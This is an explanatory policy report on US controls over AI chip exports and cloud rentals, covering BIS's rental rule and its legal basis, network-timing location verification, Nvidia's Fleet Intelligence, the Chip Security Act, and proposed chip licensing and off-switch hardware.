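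The limit can also seem too high if the aim is to deny China useful AI rather than only the largest training runs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which computes as fast as an H100 but has slower links to other chips. V3 was among the strongest openly released models of its time. A customer could get that many chip-hours from 757 H100s in about five months, and would not need a licence as long as those chips provided a minority of the data centre's computing. The same chips could also run a finished model for a great many users. The limit applies to how much computing a customer can use at once, so a company may stay just below it indefinitely.

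A company can also rent from several providers. In theory, the reference run would fit into 43 unconnected data centres with just under 758 H100s each. Training one model across all of them would be very difficult, and the traffic between them might make them "linked" in BIS's sense. But each provider would know only about its own share, and the licence requirement depends on knowledge. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposed adding up each customer's computing across unrelated providers, but nobody is required to do this. Operators may also start splitting capacity themselves, since Morrison Foerster suggest that those with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

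So changing the threshold would not fix much on its own. A higher one would exempt the cloud provider with a hundred small customers, and a lower one would make it harder to split a run, but only a shared count would reveal a split. BIS could also routinely grant licences just above the threshold and refuse them for large clusters. It has promised case-by-case review, so the real limit will depend on decisions it has yet to make.

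### Did BIS have the power to do this?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, but it does not mention renting. BIS's legal case for controlling chips that will be rented out is strongest for new shipments, because section 744.24 requires a seller to get a licence to send a physical chip, and BIS has long restricted goods according to what the buyer intends to do with them. The case is a little weaker when the use of a chip changes later, but the regulations already define a transfer within a country to include a new end use.

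The case against BIS draws mostly on its own conduct. For years, BIS advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export. WilmerHale points out that it then supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, which Congress has not granted. A court could reasonably ask why BIS wanted a statute if it already had the authority it now claims.

The legal basis is weakest for existing services. If a data centre lawfully received its chips in 2024 and has rented them to the same Chinese customers ever since, nobody is exporting anything and the use has not changed. WilmerHale note that BIS does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift. The threat of "future export restrictions" may be a way round this, as BIS clearly can refuse the operator more chips.

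The new reading of the 2023 control also raises a problem of fairness. BIS advises companies that breached the control to report themselves, presumably including some that had relied on its earlier advice. National Law Review treats the reading as retroactive and mocks it, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". The politicians who welcomed the rule have not helped BIS's case. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, praised the rule for closing loopholes that China had used for years, but if BIS is right about the 2023 control, the largest of those arrangements were already illegal.

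Courts may not settle these questions soon. Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge a federal rule. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or given no fair warning, but it might have to wait until BIS tried to penalise it. Few companies will want to challenge BIS this way while they depend on it for licences. The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt about future cases, which is probably the best reason for the Senate to pass it even though the rule is already in force.

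### American data centres and other countries' laws

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Chips installed there have never been exported, so National Law Review concludes that section 744.24 does not apply when customers rent them. A Chinese company that can't get 1,000 H100s in Japan without a licence could rent them in Virginia under this rule. Other laws would still stop some customers, such as those under sanctions.

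This fits Egan and Heim's preference for keeping Chinese customers on American clouds. But they assumed providers would have KYC duties, and the 2024 proposal, which came closest to creating any, has not been finalized. Like the earlier export controls, the new rule does not address dangerous training runs by American companies.

The EU, the UK and China do not appear to have a comparable rule. Under the EU's AI Act, the duties that begin at 10²⁵ FLOP fall on the model's developer, not on the cloud company that supplied the chips. The EU's cybersecurity rules for cloud companies don't require them to find out who owns a customer or how much computing it has bought. The EU comes closest in its sanctions against Russia, which since October 2025 have restricted the sale of AI and high-performance computing services to Russian customers. Britain also regulates cloud companies mainly for cybersecurity.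 Companies in both places must avoid dealing with anyone under sanctions, so many already check customers' names against a list, but this is much narrower than KYC for compute.

China goes further than any of them on identity. Its 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires cloud companies to obtain customers' real identities, whatever the size of the order. Because the law is meant to catch fraudsters, it sets no threshold for computing power and does not require companies to find out what a customer is training.

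## Can a chip prove where it is?

The November 2026 rule makes sellers find out who will use their chips, but that information is of little use if someone later moves the chips to another country. Location verification means checking where a chip is after delivery. The leading method times how long the chip takes to answer a signed message, which can show that the chip is within some distance of a particular server. If the chip doesn't answer, the method shows nothing about where it is.

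### How the timing works

GPS signals are too weak to reach chips inside a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. In their 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, proposed using network delay instead. They concede that this method is much less precise than GPS, but argue that it is harder to fake and precise enough for export controls.

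The method relies on attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of its identity and software state with a secret key stored inside it. Suppose a company has told BIS that one of its chips is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a trusted "landmark" server is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away.

1. The server sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
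3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature came from the right chip.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance the chip could be from Kuala Lumpur.

The number has to be new each time. Otherwise the owner could record one answer and have an ordinary computer in Johor replay it after the chip had left. The distance in the last step follows from the speed of the signal:

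distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. Because the signal goes there and back, each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance.

The fastest possible reply from Johor takes 3 milliseconds. Cables don't run straight and equipment along the way adds delay, so suppose the reply takes 7. The chip is then within 700 km of Kuala Lumpur. If a smuggler has taken it to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, a reply over fibre takes at least about 25 milliseconds. A relay in Johor doesn't help the smuggler, because it can't produce the signature and has to wait for the chip in Shenzhen.

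A circle of 700 km around Kuala Lumpur also includes Singapore and parts of Indonesia and Thailand. The test therefore can't confirm that the chip is in Johor, but it does rule out China.

Network congestion can only slow a reply, so the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. The time the chip spends signing also adds to the measured distance. If signing takes 20 milliseconds, the test can show only that a chip in the next room is within 2,000 km. The server can correct for this, but it can safely subtract only the shortest time that signing could take.

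An owner can always delay a chip's replies to make it seem farther away than it is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes estimating a chip's distance from each of several landmark servers and working out its most likely position. Deliberate delays would distort those estimates, but the maximum distance implied by each reply time would still be valid. A cautious regulator would draw a circle around each server with that maximum distance as its radius, and conclude only that the chip is somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap.

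Smugglers could also make a chip seem closer than it is if the regulator converts reply times into distances using ordinary internet speeds. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that they could lease "dark fibre", spare cable for their own use, to get unusually fast replies. Suppose normal traffic in the region covers only 50 km per millisecond of round trip. A chip in Shenzhen with a direct line to Kuala Lumpur might reply in 26 milliseconds and appear to be 1,300 km away. The regulator can avoid this error by using the physical limit instead. Strictly, that limit is the speed of light in air, which radio links approach, or 150 km per millisecond of round trip. At that speed, a reply from Shenzhen would take at least about 17 milliseconds, still far longer than the 7 from Johor.

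The owner may not want a foreign server to record where its chips are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a chip with a suitable secure processor could do the timing itself, without identifying itself to the landmark. The chip could then sign a statement that it was in a permitted area and reveal nothing more.

### Keys, servers and silence

The calculation is only useful if the chip's key is still inside the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that somebody with physical access may be able to extract the key. An ordinary computer in Johor could then answer every challenge while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would normally have to repeat the extraction for every chip, which is a serious obstacle with a shipment of 10,000. But a design flaw that exposed keys to software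 could make extraction easy. Tee and Happel propose recognising chips by physical fingerprints instead. Their method is still a proof of concept, but it re-identified up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests.

Landmarks also have to be close to the chips. A chip in Hanoi might take 30 milliseconds to reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,000 km away, and that time would be just as consistent with a chip in Shenzhen. A server in Hanoi would help a lot, but Nanning, in China, is only about 330 km away, so the server could rule it out only if the reply arrived within about 3 milliseconds. IAPS estimated that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 servers, according to Transformer. The servers would also need protection, because an intruder who controlled one could falsify its measurements.

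A regulator also needs to know where each chip is supposed to be. Knowing that a chip is within 700 km of Kuala Lumpur is of little use if nobody recorded whether its licence was for Johor or Frankfurt, or if the first buyer has since sold it. IAPS and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore recommend a central register of chips alongside the timing tests.

The biggest limitation is that a chip can't respond until someone has installed it and connected it to a network. Smugglers typically divert chips in transit, according to Transformer, and timing can't detect the diversion at that stage. The server can't distinguish a chip in a crate in Johor from one running offline in Shenzhen. A missing response doesn't prove diversion, because the chip might be broken, in storage, or on a network that its owner keeps offline for security.

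Unusual silence can still be a useful lead. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s in which operators replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year (nine in every 2,000) because of hardware and memory failures. If 200 of 2,000 chips stopped answering in the same month, breakdowns probably wouldn't explain it, and an inspector would have good reason to visit. A regulator could also require every chip to answer within a set time of delivery, so a chip that went missing on the way would show up as overdue.

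Frequent tests matter for the same reason. A chip that was in Johor when tested in January could be in Shenzhen by March, and its owner could say it stopped responding because it was down for maintenance.

### What tests have shown

Engineers have already demonstrated the method on H100s, with a prototype that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls "rudimentary". Transformer reports that its landmarks were servers on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, which suggests that a network could start without new buildings or equipment. Neither source gives a measured accuracy, so the demonstration shows that an H100 can take part in the exchange but not how far the result narrows down its location.

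*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports an experiment that timed signals between a rented cloud machine and measuring points at known places, then compared the results with the machine's true site and 11 decoy sites around the world. The timings were consistent with the true site and ruled out nine of the decoys, but they were also consistent with the other two. The experiment timed the machine as a whole, so it is better evidence of how well timing can locate a machine than of how secure a chip's signature is.

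One of the 169 measuring points that responded in that experiment returned a time that was physically impossible for its registered location. Most likely, its operator had recorded the location incorrectly. The method discarded its result because it disagreed with the others, which is a good reason to test each chip against several landmarks.

Estimates of how long a full system would take vary. In mid-2025, Scher and Thiergart rated timing-based tracking as highly feasible but two to four years away in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* estimates about a year, and Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of as little as six months. The estimates probably differ partly because they assume different levels of security. A software update that catches careless smugglers can be ready much sooner than a system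 that one hostile state would trust another to run.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia now sells many of the chips in question with access to a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. It announced the service in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. In its technical description, Nvidia presents the service mainly as a tool for keeping large data centres running well.

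The customer installs a small program, or "agent", on each server. The agent collects telemetry (routine readings such as power use, temperature, memory errors and the health of the links between chips) and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent can read the server's settings but not change them. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so customers can check what it collects.

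The agent also supports attestation, in which the chip measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the results with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with reference values from when Nvidia built the firmware and returns a pass or fail. These checks run daily or whenever the customer asks.

Whether a chip can do this depends on its generation:

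| Generation | Example | Telemetry | Attestation through Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | GB300 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |

The prototype showed that the H100 can sign challenges, so the gap appears to be in the service rather than the chip. Still, the service leaves out many older chips, including the H200s that the neocloud in the earlier example wanted to rent out.

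Attestation shows that a chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered, but not where the chip is. Nvidia's technical description includes no timing test, and the dashboard groups machines into zones by where the customer enrolled them. Before the launch, however, an Nvidia official said the software could estimate a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which relays an article in The Register, describes network delay as part of the data that the chip signs.

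The physical guarantee described above holds if Nvidia's server measures the delay on a fresh, signed challenge. If the agent measures and reports the delay instead, the guarantee depends on the customer's machine, which a dishonest customer controls. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during government audits.

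Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* (The Business Times, 30 November 2026). That is about three times as many chips as the reference run would need, but a small share of the world's stock. The figure is a count of installations, so it doesn't show how many locations Nvidia has checked. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every user.

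A smuggler has no reason to install the agent voluntarily. On 30 November, Nvidia ordered neoclouds outside the United States to install it. This could change which chips the service covers, since a missing agent would then be suspicious.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress may soon require some form of verification. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version in March 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that go abroad.

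The term is broader than it sounds. A July 2025 draft, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several kinds:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
- regular certification by an American company, or its subsidiary, that it can account for all the chips and has kept them under secure control;
- timing tests with a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
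- any other method that Commerce finds can verify location with significant confidence.

The draft doesn't require a chip to have all of these. An American cloud company with a data centre in Johor might only have to certify that its chips are still there. A Malaysian neocloud couldn't use that option under the July 2025 wording, so it would need inspections, timing tests or something else that Commerce accepted. The draft also states that it does not direct Commerce to require chips to contain location hardware or a kill switch.

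*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the March 2026 text and compares its deadlines with the original bill's. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the quoted provisions are clear enough. The last column assumes the bill becomes law at the end of December 2026 with these deadlines unchanged.

| Step | Original bill, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Latest date |
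|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Companies must report problems to BIS | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if suitable, within 2 years of the assessment | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

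Commerce could move faster than these upper limits. Rehman thinks industry pressure led to the extra time, and that the delay is dangerous because AI is advancing so fast. But given the estimates above, a year seems reasonable for the first step if the method is a software update.

The reporting duty changed too. Under the July 2025 draft, an exporter had to tell BIS if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The March 2026 text requires a report whenever the mechanism still fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has not been diverted. An exporter would therefore have to report a chip that stopped responding, even if nobody had evidence of where it was. This may be the most useful provision in the bill, because the method's main weakness is that chips can stop responding.

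Rehman also points out two weaknesses in the drafting. The text calls for "periodic" inspections without saying they must be random or at short notice, so an owner might have time to bring chips back or hide them. It also lets Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and user but doesn't require it to. Without that record, there is nothing reliable to check an inspector's findings or a landmark server's results against.

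The requirement applies when someone exports or re-exports a chip, or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips already abroad when the rule begins would therefore seem not to be covered until they change hands or move to another country.

By 4 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passage. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had approved adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the congressional leaders needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law. As of that date, though, Congress had not released the final text or voted on it. Eastland's sources said the changes were minimal, and she describes the requirement as a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If that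 wording is accurate, an exporter may still be able to comply without any signal from the chip.

### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical question with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

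Foster wants the bill to pass, and his account is secondhand. The scope of the remark is also unclear. The bill accepts inspections and company certifications, so Nvidia could say it was able to comply without believing that timing tests would stop a determined smuggler.

The same breadth makes it hard to defend calling the whole bill "potentially infeasible". BIS already carries out inspections, and the March text requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" and reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The objection must therefore be about timing tests, and most of the evidence on those is against the association. An H100 prototype existed before the association made its claim, and Nvidia had already described location estimates based on network delay. Since then, Nvidia has told its foreign neocloud customers to install software that it says can verify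 where their chips are. Foster's account fits Nvidia's behaviour better than the association's statement does.

The criticism that location verification is untested is fairer, since nobody appears to have published a trial with thousands of chips, many owners and people trying to cheat. In July 2025 the association and other industry bodies asked for a full technical review before any legislation. The bill instead sets a deadline and lets Commerce choose the technique. That makes sense for catching careless smugglers, but it would be a gamble if the government relied on timing alone.

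Timing tests would need only a few hundred servers and need not be continuous. This partly answers Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage*, which argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because it would need vast infrastructure and close international cooperation. The article's stronger point is that location means little without context, since a chip in Singapore may still be used by a customer with ties to China. Timing tests can't detect that, so a regulator would still need the customer checks in the November 2026 rule.

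### What would it cost?

The published dollar figures come from the 2024 IAPS work, which estimated that firmware development would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year (100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each). The upper server figure works out to $125 per GPU a year across the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers, or $12.50 across a million. The estimates leave out keeping a register, repairing chips that stop responding and investigating suspicious results, which could easily cost more than the firmware and servers.

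*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is a newer and more cautious assessment. It concludes that location verification would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". But the researchers think the method's shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention.

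They compared the methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They judged timing tests and physical inspections the most feasible, ahead of inventory software, video inspections and having owners mail chips to an inspector. They considered timing tests more cost-effective than physical inspections and easier to scale in the long term. This makes sense because inspectors have to visit every new site, whereas an existing landmark server can test many more chips at little extra cost.

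Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review, reported that CSET had found signals from the chip to be the cheapest option, but CSET claimed only that timing is more cost-effective than physical inspection over the long run. A signed letter from a company would almost certainly be cheaper than either, but much easier to fake.

CSET recommends a central timing system, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Each method covers some of the other's weaknesses. Dummy servers with copied serial numbers might fool an inspector, as US prosecutors allege smugglers tried to do, but they can't sign the timing system's challenge. Inspectors can also open a crate of chips that have never been online, which the timing system can't check. CSET would at first let each company choose its method, then have BIS decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one. The Chip Security Act would allow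 something close to this, provided that Commerce doesn't let the cheapest option become permanent before anyone has tested the others.

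## Could a chip refuse work that has not been authorised?

Location tests can reveal that a chip has gone missing, but the chip keeps working for whoever has it. Engineers have proposed chips that would not work, or would not do certain kinds of work, without authorisation. The best-known proposal is offline licensing, in which a chip needs a valid, expiring licence to work but does not need a constant connection. No chipmaker appears to sell an AI accelerator that does this on a government's behalf, though parts of the technology exist.

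### One chip through a licence cycle

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version that could run on existing chips as firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. Its sample licence is a small file containing a chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of 10¹⁵ clock cycles. An H100 runs about 1.8 billion clock cycles a second at full speed, so the allowance lasts a little over six days.

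Suppose the chip in Johor from the earlier example is an H100 that needs these licences.

1. The owner sends the chip's ID to the regulator. If the owner is allowed to use the chip, the regulator signs a licence with its private key and sends it back.
2. When the chip starts up, it checks that the licence carries its own ID, that the number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible figure and that the signature is the regulator's.
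3. The chip permanently records the licence number and adds the 10¹⁵ cycles to its meter.
4. It works normally on any job while the meter counts down.
5. At zero it stops and looks for another licence. If there isn't one, it does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

The ID stops the owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the number stops them from using it twice on the same chip.

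Over 90 days, the reference run would use about 14 licences per chip, or 455,000 in total. Software could handle most of the requests, and Petrie would ideally let each chip store several licences in advance so that a late renewal didn't interrupt the work. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, an interruption that idled all 32,500 H100s would waste $65,000 an hour.

Suppose a smuggler unplugs the chip and takes it to Shenzhen. In Petrie's simplest design, a chip loses the rest of its current allowance when its power is cut, so it can run there only if it has an unused licence. One licence lets it work for a little over six days, and then it stops. The regulator doesn't have to find the chip or send it an order to switch off, which the new owner could block. For this reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes expiry as the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch.

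But a licence is only a file, so the company in Johor could claim that it still had the chip, obtain a new licence and email it to Shenzhen. The regulator would therefore need an inspection or a timing test before each renewal. Location verification and licensing work better together, since a chip that didn't respond to the timing test wouldn't get its next licence.

An owner could also save up licences, because Petrie's meter runs only while the chip is working and an unused licence never expires. He suggests that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more. Giving each licence an expiry date on the calendar would deal with stockpiling more directly, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner couldn't turn back. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable real-time clock as a requirement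 for any rule that depends on time.

The length of a licence is a compromise. To record used licences, the chip needs memory that its owner can't rewrite, such as tiny fuses that it can blow but never reset. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of these available. If each licence used one fuse and the chip had 100, six-day licences would use them up in about 20 months. Month-long licences would last more than eight years, but a smuggled chip could then run for a month on each unused licence. With longer licences, a chip also loses more of its allowance, on average, each time it loses power.

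An expired licence could slow the chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a version from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, the reference run would need 3.25 million H100s instead of 32,500.

Designers also differ on what the meter should count. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip an allowance in FLOP, so that training runs above a certain size would always need new permission. Petrie prefers clock cycles because every AI chip can already count them and he only wants to turn chips on or off. Neither count distinguishes training from running a finished model.

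### Limits on linking chips

A regulator could instead limit how many chips an owner can combine. Ansari describes a proposal that grew out of a BIS request for comment, under which chips could exchange data at full speed only within an authorised group, or "pod". Traffic to chips outside the pod would have to stay below 1 gigabyte a second, whereas H100s in the same server can exchange up to 900.

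If a pod could hold 256 H100s, a developer with a single pod would need about 31 years for the reference run and about 15 months for the final training of DeepSeek's V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours. A limit of this size would therefore rule out the largest training runs but only delay a model like V3, and it would not affect most university laboratories.

A developer may be able to get around the limit by training one model across several pods. For a model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, a full set of updates is 200 gigabytes, which takes 200 seconds to send at 1 gigabyte a second. That is too slow for ordinary training, in which chips exchange updates every few seconds. But Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model whose developers trained it at sites on several continents and synchronised them only once every 38 minutes. At that interval, a 200-second transfer would take less than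 a tenth of the time. The largest models trained this way had about 10 billion weights, far fewer than a leading model, so the method doesn't yet defeat the limit for frontier training. Ansari still relays a warning that the long-term value of such limits is "increasingly questionable".

He also found no published analysis of how slow the links would have to be to block frontier training without harming other supercomputing, such as climate simulation. Without one, a regulator would have to guess where to set the speed limit.

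The US government has considered a version that needs no new chips. According to TrendForce, which cites Reuters, a draft export rule would have exempted some buyers from licensing if the chipmaker monitored the chips after export and the buyer ran software to stop the chips from joining large clusters. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026 without explanation. Because the software would have run on the buyer's own machines, it would have restrained dishonest buyers much less than honest ones.

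### Signed records and programmable rules

Chips could also produce signed records of their work, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls "receipts". Whenever a chip passed a partial result to another chip, it would attach a receipt stating how many FLOP had gone into that result. The next chip would add its own FLOP and pass on the sum. The receipts would then give the total for the finished model. The developer could show a regulator a single signed statement, such as "less than 10²⁶ FLOP", without revealing how it trained the model.

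Receipts would therefore supply what a cloud bill lacks, the amount of computing that went into one particular model.

It is harder to prove that a developer has *not* trained something, because the developer has to account for all of its chips' time, including idle time. If the owner of the 32,500 H100s had receipts for only 70% of their time over 90 days, the missing 30% would be enough for a secret run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU's threshold. Receipts can also miss outside computing. A developer might use unmonitored chips to generate training data with another model, which the receipts would record as ordinary data. The proposal describes this as an open problem, though probably a solvable one.

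Another kind of record is a series of snapshots of the model's weights, which the developer saves at intervals during training. An inspector can then rerun a few stretches of the training and check that each leads from one snapshot to the next. Both sides would have to trust the computers that do the checking, and Ansari reports that researchers have not yet developed such computers that are both efficient and provably secure.

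The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie and three colleagues proposed in 2025 in work commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. It adds a second chip, the "guarantee processor", between the AI chip and everything else. This processor can read the data and instructions passing in and out and sign receipts. It can also block work that breaks a rule, if its owner or a government has set it up to do so. Both chips sit inside a sealed casing. If the casing detects an attempt to open it, it erases the secret keys, and it can also destroy the AI chip by blowing fuses.

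Because the guarantee processor is programmable, governments could change the rules without replacing the hardware. One rule might require a developer to run a specified safety test at intervals during any large training run, and halt the run if the model scored too high on a dangerous skill. Another might let a model's weights leave the chip only in encrypted form, for use on other approved chips. To stop owners from avoiding new rules, the processor could block the AI chip unless the owner installed an update every three months or so. The same hardware could also be set to report activity without blocking anything. Between these two options, owners could lock their chips into a rule for a fixed time and prove to others that they had done so.

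A chip cannot enforce a rule about something it cannot detect. A program that searches for security holes does the same computation whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Nor can a chip enforce a rule that a model must be "safe" until somebody turns it into a precise test. The guarantee processor would also slow the AI chip, because all of the chip's traffic would pass through it, and Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of the slowdown.

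Petrie and his colleagues expect full physical security to take several years. They suggest starting with a custom network card that would act as the guarantee processor for a whole server, protected by locks, seals and cameras. This would be enough for a cooperative data centre, but a hostile government would have little reason to trust it.

### What exists and what would take years

Ansari rates each of his 20 mechanisms by readiness. "Near-term" means the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has set out a clear way to build it. The table gives his ratings for the designs in this section.

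| Design | Rating, April 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Licence checks that use existing security features | Near-term | Protection against an owner who attacks the hardware |
| Licence checks and off-switches that resist a hostile state | Requires R&D | New chips |
| A FLOP meter inside the chip | Requires R&D | Existing counters are open to tampering |
| Signed training records, including FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Secure and efficient methods of checking |
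| Cluster limits imposed outside the chip | Near-term | Training methods that need little communication |
| Speed limits built into the chip | Speculative | No such chips exist |
| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative | Who holds the keys, and what happens if one party doesn't respond |

Many of the estimates Ansari uses come from two 2024 reports. One, from RAND, suggested that engineers could add limits set by a licence to the H100's existing counters. It also found a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features on processors they already have. The other, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, estimated, as mentioned earlier, that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take another four years to spread. If chipmakers began in January 2027, the first chips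 would arrive between mid-2028 and early 2031, and enough would be in use between mid-2032 and early 2035.

Petrie's timetable for firmware is much shorter. He estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version and about a year until it could reach chips in use. This is consistent with CNAS, because firmware alone doesn't protect against physical attack, and Petrie also allows two to four years for a more secure hardware version. He would use the same licences for both, so a regulator could set up its approval process while engineers worked on the new chips.

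More than two years after the CNAS estimate, Ansari still classed the hardware designs as having no working prototypes. This is weak evidence that they are hard to build, because no government had required them and few customers would want them. A better reason for caution is that much of the detailed design work comes from one researcher, Petrie. He wrote the firmware proposal, is first author of the FlexHEG overview and designed the best-developed hardware off-switch. He recommends that outside experts audit and attack the firmware before anyone relies on it.

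His off-switch design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a piece of essential circuitry and needs a licence. At 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects that blocks this small leave too little room for protection against physical attack, but blocks twice the size would still take up only 1%. The silicon would therefore probably cost less than the years of design and testing.

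Ansari recommends existing counters for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate, but says agreements between states would need something closer to FlexHEG. With the many small blocks, an attacker must defeat more than one. A single guarantee processor is easier to enclose, but its failure would compromise everything.

### Chips already sold

Firmware is the only licensing design that could easily be applied to chips already in use. Nvidia's public documents indicate that the H100 rejects firmware the company hasn't signed and can reject outdated versions. A licence check needs both features, since otherwise the owner could load firmware without the check. Petrie could not establish whether the H100 has enough secure memory left to record used licences. If it doesn't, the chip could request a new authorisation from the regulator each time it started up, but this would require more frequent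 contact.

Owners would still have to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring it by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier export licences for future purchases. Attestation could then show that the owner had complied. These incentives might work well on a cloud company that planned to buy more chips, but a smuggler has no warranty to lose and would never install the update. Licensing could therefore prevent future diversion but would not disable chips that had already been diverted.

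There are so many older chips that the world's stock at the end of 2025 could support more than 500 reference runs at once. If the stock of AI computing doubled every year, those chips would make up only a sixteenth of it after four years, but the ones still working could do as much as before. Licensing would therefore do more to control the much larger training runs of the 2030s than runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The FlexHEG proposal has a similar stated limit, as it is expected to govern only the most compute-intensive AI.

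### Could a lock hold against the chip's owner?

Most computer security protects a machine's owner from outsiders, but a licence check has to work against the owner, who has the chip in hand and can take as long as necessary to defeat the check. Researchers have repeatedly broken protections of this kind in commercial processors. RAND, quoted by Ansari, warned that the H100's existing security features, which protect cloud customers from one another, "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

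The designers reply that the lock doesn't have to be unbreakable if breaking it takes separate work on every chip. If an expert laboratory could defeat one chip a day, 89 such laboratories would take a year to unlock the 32,500 H100s needed for the reference run. This defence depends on the firmware having no flaws, because an owner could exploit the same flaw on every chip with little extra work. Petrie therefore wants firmware to be tested thoroughly before each release, and chips to reject an old version once its replacement has been installed.

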